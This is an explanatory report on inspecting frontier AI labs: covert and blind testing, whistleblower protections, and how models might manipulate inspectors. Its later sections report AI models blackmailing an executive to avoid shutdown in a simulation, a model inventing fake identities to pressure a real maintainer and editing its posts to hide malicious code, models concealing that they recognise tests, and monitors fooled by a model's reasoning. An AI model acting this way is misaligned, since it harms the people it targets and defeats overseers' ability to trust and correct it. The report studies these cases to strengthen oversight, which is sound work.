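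An ordinary account also makes it harder for a lab to pick out test questions from millions of others. But it gives access only to models already on sale, and labs suspend customers who keep asking for help with weapons or hacking. Some labs now check identities too. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models. A lab could agree in advance to let an inspectorate run covert tests and promise not to sue the testers, without being told when the tests will happen or which accounts they will use.

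Code names hide a model's maker from the person judging it. LMArena lets labs enter unreleased models under invented names, so that voters can't favour a company they like. An evaluation organisation could hide the makers from its own staff in the same way. A Transluce employee who doesn't know whether an answer came from OpenAI or Anthropic can't favour the company whose employees donate more. Somebody else has to remove the clues first, because a model's answers often name its maker.

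Unannounced visits work even when the inspected party knows every inspector's name. The IAEA may carry out some of its routine inspections in Iran at random and without notice, and it found the undeclared change to the centrifuges at Fordow this way. It must still tell Iran, where practicable, roughly when to expect inspections.

Random timing is powerful against frequent violations and weak against rare ones:

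chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − share of days with a violation)^(number of visits)

If a lab switches off its monitoring on 10 per cent of days, twelve random checks a year have a 72 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it does so on 1 per cent of days, the chance falls to 11 per cent. If checks are announced, a lab that wants to cheat can leave its monitoring on for the day of the check. Embedded evaluators are well placed to make random checks because they are already in the building and can ask for a particular day's records on the spot.

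### Hiding a test from the model

A model may detect that it is being tested even when the lab doesn't know a test is under way. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and cut pollution until the test ended. Researchers at West Virginia University measured much higher emissions when they drove the cars on ordinary roads. The software responded to how the test was done, regardless of who was doing it.

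AI models now often recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AI Security Institute tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor.

Hiding the tester's name will do little to stop a model from recognising a test, because the clues are mostly in the test itself. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an older Meta model. Simple statistical classifiers could use that activity to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, and they correctly labelled existing safety tests as tests. Evaluators should still remove their organisation's name from file names and instructions.

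Evaluators also cannot count on a model to reveal that it suspects a test. IAPS reports that, in the British institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent for its predecessor.

The best way to disguise a test from the model is probably to use realistic material, such as real customers' requests with the personal details removed. The labs hold most of this material, and an evaluator who asks for it has to tell the lab who is asking and roughly why. An embedded evaluator can use real requests, but only with the lab's knowledge. An evaluator with a covert account can hide from the lab but has to invent tasks, which the model may recognize as tests. An inspectorate that worries about both the lab and the model will need both methods and should compare the results.

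## When may confidential information be disclosed in the public interest?

An inspector who finds a serious danger should be free to report it to an official with the power to act, regardless of any confidentiality agreement the inspector has signed. American law doesn't clearly protect a private AI evaluator who does this. Giving documents to activists or journalists is harder to justify, because inspectors often see only part of the evidence and can be wrong. People who leak for money or for a foreign government can't claim to be acting in the public interest, but in each of the three disputes below, one side calls the disclosure a breach of trust and the other calls it a warning.

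### The Douma inspectors

Dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two months later, a group of academics who doubted such attacks published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Two gas cylinders had been found, one on a rooftop and the other on a bed in a room with a hole in the ceiling. Henderson thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene.

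The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and describes his part in the Douma inquiry as minor. He had helped the mission from its command post in Damascus and measured one of the sites, but he was not a member of the mission. In July 2018 the team leader told him to stop contacting outside companies about the cylinders. He then recruited university professors, told them the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. The investigators found documents on the drive from the OPCW's most secret category.

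"Inspector B" was Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission who helped write its interim report. According to the investigators, he confirmed in writing that he agreed with the version the OPCW released. His contract ended in August 2018, but he kept discussing secret material with OPCW staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The investigators' report calls both men's breaches deliberate and serious. It found insufficient evidence that either of them had given the assessment to the website, so nobody has established who leaked it.

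Both men had refused to cooperate with the investigators, and each has given his account publicly. In *Statement by Ian Henderson*, Henderson (2020) told a UN meeting convened by Russia that he was "not a whistleblower" but a specialist with concerns. He said that in July 2018 managers had replaced the inspectors who went to Douma with a new "core team", and that this team reversed what the inspectors had believed without explaining why. Russia submitted a summary of his remarks to the United Nations (2020).

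Whelan (2026), in The Grayzone, a website sympathetic to his case, says he first tried to raise the matter internally. In March 2019 he wrote to Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, to complain that the final report had left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who in his account had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He asked for a meeting but did not get one, and in June Arias replied by reminding him of his secrecy agreement. Whelan also quotes an email, which he says the OPCW later submitted in court, telling staff that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". In October 2019 he took his complaints to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex", and WikiLeaks published internal documents over the following weeks.

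The OPCW censured Whelan, and he appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 it ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000; he had originally sought €350,000. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) points out that the tribunal ruled only on the disciplinary procedure, although his supporters presented the ruling as proof that he was right about Douma. It also notes that Whelan's own draft report, which his supporters treated as suppressed proof, had not ruled out a chemical attack.

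Later evidence strongly suggests that the two inspectors were wrong about the attack. OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the rooftop killed 43 people, whom its investigators identified by name. The investigators also tested whether somebody could have thrown the other cylinder from a neighbouring building. The tallest was 16 metres above the hole. An object falling that far reaches about 18 metres per second (the square root of 2 × 9.8 × 16), but simulations showed that the cylinder needed to reach at least 50 metres per second to break through the roof. A replica dropped from 16 metres did not break through. The damage did not look as if explosives had caused it either.

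The investigators also simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and found that a drop from a height of roughly 140 to 250 metres would produce the right speed. According to Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020), this conflicts with Henderson's assessment, which assumed that the cylinders could not have fallen from less than 500 metres. Three engineering studies commissioned by the Fact-Finding Mission had also contradicted him.

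Syria never let the 2023 team visit the site, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. But some witnesses have changed their accounts since the Assad government fell. Two doctors and a nurse told Abou Rahal (2024, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*) that the government had forced them to mislead international investigators.

The inspectors were very probably wrong about the attack, but the OPCW still treated Whelan unfairly. Both men had stopped working on the inquiry about seven months before it ended, and the mission did most of its analysis in those months. An AI evaluator on a six-week posting could make the same mistake by concluding that the lab had hidden a problem that it later fixed. The OPCW might have contained the dispute if it had let an independent scientist compare the complaints with the full file. Arias's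 reminder about secrecy gave Whelan no reason to think that anyone had made that comparison.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She came to believe that her colleagues were too gentle with Goldman and began secretly recording them. The New York Fed dismissed her on 23 May 2012. In September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of her recordings, which ran to about 46 hours.

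Some of the recordings concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares temporarily, which helped Santander meet a European capital rule. Segarra's boss, Michael Silva, called the deal "legal but shady". Yet the examiners raised it only mildly with Goldman, and one later suggested telling the bank not to take their questions as criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such things. On another recording, Silva pressed Segarra to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but she refused and lost her job soon afterwards.

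The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. The recordings show that she and her boss disagreed and that the examiners were deferential, which fits what David Beim had found there in 2009. They don't establish why she was dismissed, since a manager can have more than one reason. The public also heard only the parts that journalists selected.

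No court ever decided why Segarra was fired. She sued under a federal law that protects employees of banking agencies who report possible violations of a law or regulation. Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014, before the recordings became public. Abrams had to assume at that stage that Segarra's factual claims were true, but she held that SR 08-08, the Federal Reserve guidance letter that Goldman had allegedly breached, was neither a law nor a regulation. She also held that the statute did not allow claims against Segarra's former supervisors as individuals, according to Steptoe's *Judge Abrams Dismisses Whistleblower Suit Against New York Fed*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015).

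This ruling is a concern for AI, where most standards are voluntary. An evaluator who reports that a lab has ignored its own safety policy, or broken a promise in the White House accord, may not be reporting anything illegal.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

The most recent dispute involves a lab's own staff. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

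OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and denies firing them for raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what they shared or which policy they broke.

The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for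 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also say the way the company talked about the dismissals has discouraged other staff from speaking openly.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and METR was there by invitation. They disagree about the reason for the dismissals, and almost everything else is allegation. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and METR's agreement with OpenAI to judge who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but told it something the permission didn't cover. OpenAI could equally have enforced a vague rule more strictly because the results were embarrassing. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it evidently trusted METR enough to work with it.

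### What should an evaluator do with such material?

Suppose a lab employee sends an evaluator a document that the evaluator suspects it has no right to see. Asking the lab's managers whether the employee had permission could get the employee fired. Using the document without asking is also risky, because under American trade secret law a person can be liable for acquiring a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that the sender was breaking a duty of confidence.

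The evaluator could stop reading and pass the document to a lawyer outside the project. The lawyer would check it against the agreement with the lab and, if it suggested a serious danger, advise which officials may lawfully receive it. The evaluator should write down when the document arrived and who opened it, so that it can later prove its findings came from material it was entitled to use.

Agreements could prevent many such cases. A lab could promise in writing that employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith are acting with permission, and list the few subjects that need approval first. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research instead limits which OpenAI employees Apollo's staff may talk to freely. That rule is clear, but under it an unapproved employee could warn Apollo about the company only with the company's knowledge.

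The statute that did not protect Segarra does forbid banks to dismiss employees for telling a federal banking agency about possible lawbreaking or a substantial danger to the public. Lab employees who confide in METR have no equivalent protection, because METR is a private organisation.

### Does the law protect outside evaluators?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on whistleblowing at frontier labs. It protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must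 update them every month on its response.

Outside evaluators are not employees of the lab, so SB 53 does not protect them. An early version of the bill would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators narrowed it. SB 53 would probably not have helped the three OpenAI researchers either, even if they had been warning of a catastrophe, because the law does not list METR as a recipient of disclosures.

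The European Union's Whistleblower Directive is much broader. It covers the self-employed, volunteers and contractors' staff, provided they learned of a breach of EU law through their work, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when officials have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An evaluator in Paris would probably qualify, but one working in San Francisco for an American nonprofit would struggle to find a European court that could help.

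The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees. It would cover people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even where no law had been broken. Segarra lost because the law she relied on had no such provision. But METR takes no payment from labs, so a lab's lawyers could argue that it is not a contractor.

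| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Does it reach outside evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Lab employees who work on serious safety risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the lab | No |
| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | The employer, national or EU authorities, sometimes the public | Probably, in Europe |
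| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US bill | Employees and independent contractors | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, some people in the company | Unclear if they are unpaid |
| Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Most federal employees | Inspectors general and others | Staff of CAISSI, the government's testing centre, but not private evaluators |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, US | Any individual | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Yes, but only against trade secret claims |

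Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity under trade secret law to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator at METR could rely on this today. The immunity would not stop the lab from ending METR's access, and it does not cover disclosures about a danger that involves no suspected violation.

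Government inspectors have stronger protection but also face criminal penalties that private evaluators don't. A CAISSI employee may report a substantial and specific danger to an inspector general, but a separate statute makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The staff who run the National Security Agency's classified test aren't covered by the ordinary whistleblower law and must use special channels. UK AISI's staff have general whistleblower protection as workers, but the Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence.

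### How inspectorates handle disagreement

Most disagreements between inspectors are not emergencies. An inspector may think a conclusion is too lenient or a method is wrong, and an inspectorate needs a way to hear such objections before the inspector gives up and goes to the press.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the most developed systems for handling staff dissent. Employees who disagree with a draft can refuse in writing to concur, and their objection goes with the draft to the official who has to sign it. They can also challenge an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion", which a small panel reviews. They can appeal the result and ask the agency to publish the case. Some staff have complained that using these procedures damaged their careers.

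In response to the Segarra affair, the Federal Reserve reviewed whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers. Its inspector general reported in 2016 that employees' willingness to share their views varied between Reserve Banks and between teams at the same bank. A written right to object may therefore be of little use to an examiner whose manager dislikes objections.

The OPCW responded to Douma mainly by tightening secrecy. The remedies in its 2020 report were more confidentiality training, a yearly declaration by staff that they know their obligations, and a review of the rules. None gave inspectors a new way to record a scientific disagreement, although one had started the affair.

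Private AI evaluators could copy the nuclear regulator's system with little effort. Any team member who disagreed with a conclusion could write a short dissent. The evaluator would publish it with the report or, if it contained secrets, state that a dissent exists. The evaluator's agreement with the lab would have to prevent the lab from redacting that statement. Even without the reasons, it would be important for readers to know that one of five team members thought a model unsafe to release.

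### What a disclosure rule would need

A dissent procedure is too slow when a lab is about to release a dangerous model and has cut the evaluators' finding from the public report. In that case, evaluators need a right to disclose the finding outside the usual channels, and the terms of that right should be clear before anyone has to use it.

The rule should name a recipient who can act on a disclosure. In California, the attorney general already receives reports from lab employees under SB 53 and could also take them from evaluators, with technical experts on call. The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. CAISSI has the expertise to assess a report, but the White House has asked its staff to report informally, so an evaluator might reasonably fear that a warning would reach the lab's political allies first.

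SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets too high a threshold for disclosures by evaluators. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A better rule would cover any serious danger to life or critical services, as well as deliberate deception of a regulator about a safety test. It should protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they are mistaken. Under such a rule, Whelan could have taken the toxicologists' opinion to an independent recipient without fear of punishment. The rule would not have protected Henderson for giving secret files to professors under false pretences. Segarra's complaint about a missing policy would have fallen below the threshold and belonged in a dissent procedure.

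Deadlines for answering a warning should match the speed of AI releases. The EU directive normally gives an authority three months to report back, and by then millions of people could be using the model. American intelligence agencies handle urgent concerns faster: an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. Three weeks would be reasonable for most AI cases, but a warning about a release only days away needs an answer within about 72 hours. If no answer came, the evaluator could publish the conclusion and the lab's name, but not the test questions, a working attack or trade secrets that the public doesn't need.

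Protection from retaliation has to bind the lab as well as the evaluator's employer. A lab can't dismiss METR's staff, but it can cancel their badges, ask METR to replace them or decline to renew the agreement, and METR might then dismiss the person who made the report. The rule should forbid both organisations from punishing anyone for a protected report and require the lab to keep access open while the recipient investigates. A contract could promise this for the length of a posting. Only legislation could stop a lab from retaliating by choosing a different evaluator the following year, and even then someone would have to prove the lab's motive.

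## Can an AI system manipulate the people who inspect it?

An AI system probably can manipulate its inspectors, although there seems to be no public case of a model persuading an evaluator to pass it. It could persuade an inspector in conversation, win the inspector's affection, or use threats and pressure. It could also distort the evidence when the inspector uses AI tools to read it. Experiments show that a model can shift a stranger's political opinions in about 15 minutes. In July 2026, a model invented people to pressure a real software maintainer.

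A model can manipulate an inspector without planning to. Developers train models partly on human approval, so a model may make an inspector's report wrong by flattering the inspector or explaining away a bad result, even if it isn't trying to pass the test.

### How far can a conversation change someone's mind?

Researchers at UK AISI and several universities ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points towards its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was also 41 per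 cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some debaters personal information about their opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the people debating it had 82 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human. If a human had an even chance of producing that change, GPT-4 would have about a 64 per cent chance.

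Inspectors mostly deal with questions of fact, so a quiz may be a closer comparison than a political debate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers towards a particular answer and gave an AI model the same task. In the first version of the study, with about 1,200 participants, people followed the model's advice roughly 68 per cent of the time and the humans' advice 60 per cent. The model was also better at steering people towards wrong answers.

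The newest work uses much stronger human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and research them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
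|---|---|---|
| Random volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

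Earlier evidence was less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined the available studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. But results varied greatly with the model and the set-up, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages. The 2026 experiments used newer models in conversation and told them to base their arguments on information, which may explain most of the disagreement.

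In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. Evaluators normally don't give that instruction, so the results show that a model could sway an inspector but provide little evidence of how often one would try.

### What makes a model persuasive?

Personal information probably matters less to an AI's persuasiveness than people fear. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's persuasive advantage over humans fell from 82 to 21 per cent when it had no personal information about the listener, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. But the 82 per cent estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 26 to 161. In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, three ways of tailoring arguments to the listener increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points. Hiding an evaluator's age, politics and opinions from the model under test would therefore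 give little protection against its arguments.

Facts matter more. In the same experiments, models told to supply information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Longer replies help mainly because they leave room for more claims. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction changed length and speed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

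Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

An evaluator who asks a model why it deleted a file could receive a long, specific technical explanation. If it contained 37 claims, checking them at five minutes each would take about three hours, whereas the median conversation in the 2026 experiments took 14 minutes. Evaluators with a deadline will be tempted to check a few claims and accept the rest.

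The effects fade over months. In the 2025 work, people kept 36 to 42 per cent of the shift after a month. The 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An evaluator on a six-week posting therefore writes the report while much of the effect remains. These experiments mostly measured one conversation per issue, but an embedded evaluator may question the same model every day.

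### The engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient

An inspector can also become attached to the system. In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory language. He talked to it about religion, rights and death, and came to believe it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this, and they examined his claims and rejected them.

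Lemoine then looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a congressional committee's staff about Google's conduct. Google put him on paid leave in June. The Washington Post reported his story a few days later, and he published a transcript he had edited together from several conversations. In July Google dismissed him for breaking its data security rules and called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded".

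Lemoine's transcript could not settle the open question of whether any AI system could have feelings. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had treated it like a robot. If the answers depend that much on how someone asks, neither set is good evidence about what the system is.

Vetting would have helped little, because he formed his belief during the work. As an employee, he was an ordinary insider, but he was doing an evaluator's job and disclosed confidential material for reasons of conscience. Nobody appears to have designed LaMDA to win him over.

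Chatbots have since become far more fluent, and researchers have studied how people grow dependent on them. A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, though lonely people may simply have used it more. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

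Flattery is probably a more common danger for evaluators than love or pity. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel, and people rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. An evaluator who asks a model whether a test plan has gaps, and is told the plan is impressively thorough, may stop looking for gaps too early.

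### Simulated blackmail

Threats worry people more than flattery, and Anthropic tested for them in 2025 by giving models control of email at a fictional company. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account, in which the model could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about the affair.

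Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found that models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates come from a fictional scenario that Anthropic wrote to leave the model few other ways to avoid shutdown. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

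*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then changed its safety training. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation. That is a real improvement, but the test is now famous, and newer models are better at recognising tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also reports four other failures in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. Mislabelling would be a serious problem for an inspector who used such a model to sort evidence.

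A model can only threaten people with information it has about them. Labs increasingly let AI agents read email, calendars and internal messages, so embedded evaluators should keep their private affairs off the lab's systems. They should also be able to tell their employer about a threat without the lab or the public learning the secret the model threatened to reveal.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

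The clearest case of a model pressuring a real person arose by accident. UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The target was a simulated network, but the institute had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off their safeguards against hacking. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

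In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created fake identities and used them to urge the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

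A maintainer's job resembles an inspector's because both decide whether to let something through. Ordinary caution was enough this time, but one refusal doesn't show how often such pressure would work, and AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The model was trying to finish its exercise and did not attempt to break out of the test environment. So an evaluator could face the same pressure from a model that isn't hostile to inspectors, if the model needed the evaluator's approval to finish a task.

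Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four such additions, the model usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm. But even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

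Five of the six other models compared showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. An evaluator who asks a model what it would do can therefore get a correct and reassuring answer that doesn't predict its behaviour.

### When the inspector's own tools mislead

Inspectors can't avoid AI tools, because the records contain more than people can read. After other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 90 working years.

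In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran new monitors that read such reasoning, they caught the other incidents but missed this one, because they relied on the model's account that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, when the company announced that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company now thinks the reasoning was biased, and regrets drawing strong conclusions from it about what the model believed.

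AI readers can also give too much weight to a speaker's status. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) kept patients' cases the same and varied how doctors argued with the AI about them. The doctors' nationality, their institution and repeated pressure all affected the AI's judgement. A tool that reads a lab's files might similarly accept an explanation because a senior researcher signed it.

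When AI models judge other models' answers, some of their preferences are unrelated to quality. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only about 65 per cent of the time when they swapped the order of two answers. It also tended to prefer longer answers. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models favoured their own writing, and that models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Newer judges may have smaller biases, but an evaluator who uses one of a lab's models to grade its others should measure those biases first.

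Summaries tend to omit qualifications an inspector needs. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. Suppose a record shows that a model refused 41 of 50 dangerous requests, all of them in English. An AI system might summarise this as "the model refuses dangerous requests", which omits the nine failures and the fact that nobody tested another language.

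Readers often don't notice when AI-written text is wrong. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) cites research in which people overestimated the accuracy of such text and relied on AI advice even when it contradicted what they knew. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI model than from a lawyer when they didn't know which had written it.

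### Would trained inspectors resist better?

Inspectors would probably resist manipulation by an AI system somewhat better than the people tested in large persuasion experiments, but not well enough to do without other safeguards. Those experiments used online volunteers who had little reason to check what they heard. Inspectors expect deception, can look at the underlying records and have colleagues to argue with. But they also spend much longer with the system and may need its help to understand the records.

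Knowledge of the subject gives modest protection against persuasion by AI. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than expert humans by 7.0 points among volunteers who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Experience seems to help people resist bad advice from tools, judging by a 2023 German study of 27 radiologists. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked them to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All of the radiologists were qualified or training to do this task, and they could check each suggestion against the scan. The most experienced graded about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 per cent to 20.

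UK AISI could test how its own evaluators compare with the participants in the two large persuasion studies. It has the methods and staff to do this because its researchers helped run both studies. It could have a model argue for a false conclusion about a test record, then count how many evaluators accept the conclusion and how many find the contrary evidence. The institute would have to tell staff in advance that such exercises happen and keep individual results out of their appraisals, or staff would learn to hide their mistakes.

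### Which defences are likely to work?

An evaluator can write down before testing what result would count as a failure, which makes it harder for a clever explanation to change the standard afterwards. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen on hiring a police chief, people changed which qualifications they considered important to favour a man, but did not do so when they had committed to the criteria first. The evaluator should keep the criteria from the lab until the test is over.

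Fixed criteria don't cover behavior that evaluators didn't anticipate. UK AISI could not have used a pass mark for hacking skill to judge a model that invented fake people. Evaluators need to be free to report findings they did not plan for, and they need to explain in writing any departure from the criteria.

An inspectorate could have the records judged by a second reader who never talks to the model. But a second reader who studies the model's reasoning can be misled by the same story, as Anthropic's monitors were. It would be safer to read what the model did before reading its explanations. Anthropic found some support for this when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from the incident without the surrounding text. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. The test used AI readers, so an inspectorate should check that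 the method works for people too.

The model's reasoning is still worth reading, since it sometimes reveals misconduct that the model's actions don't. The second reader should record a provisional judgement before reading it.

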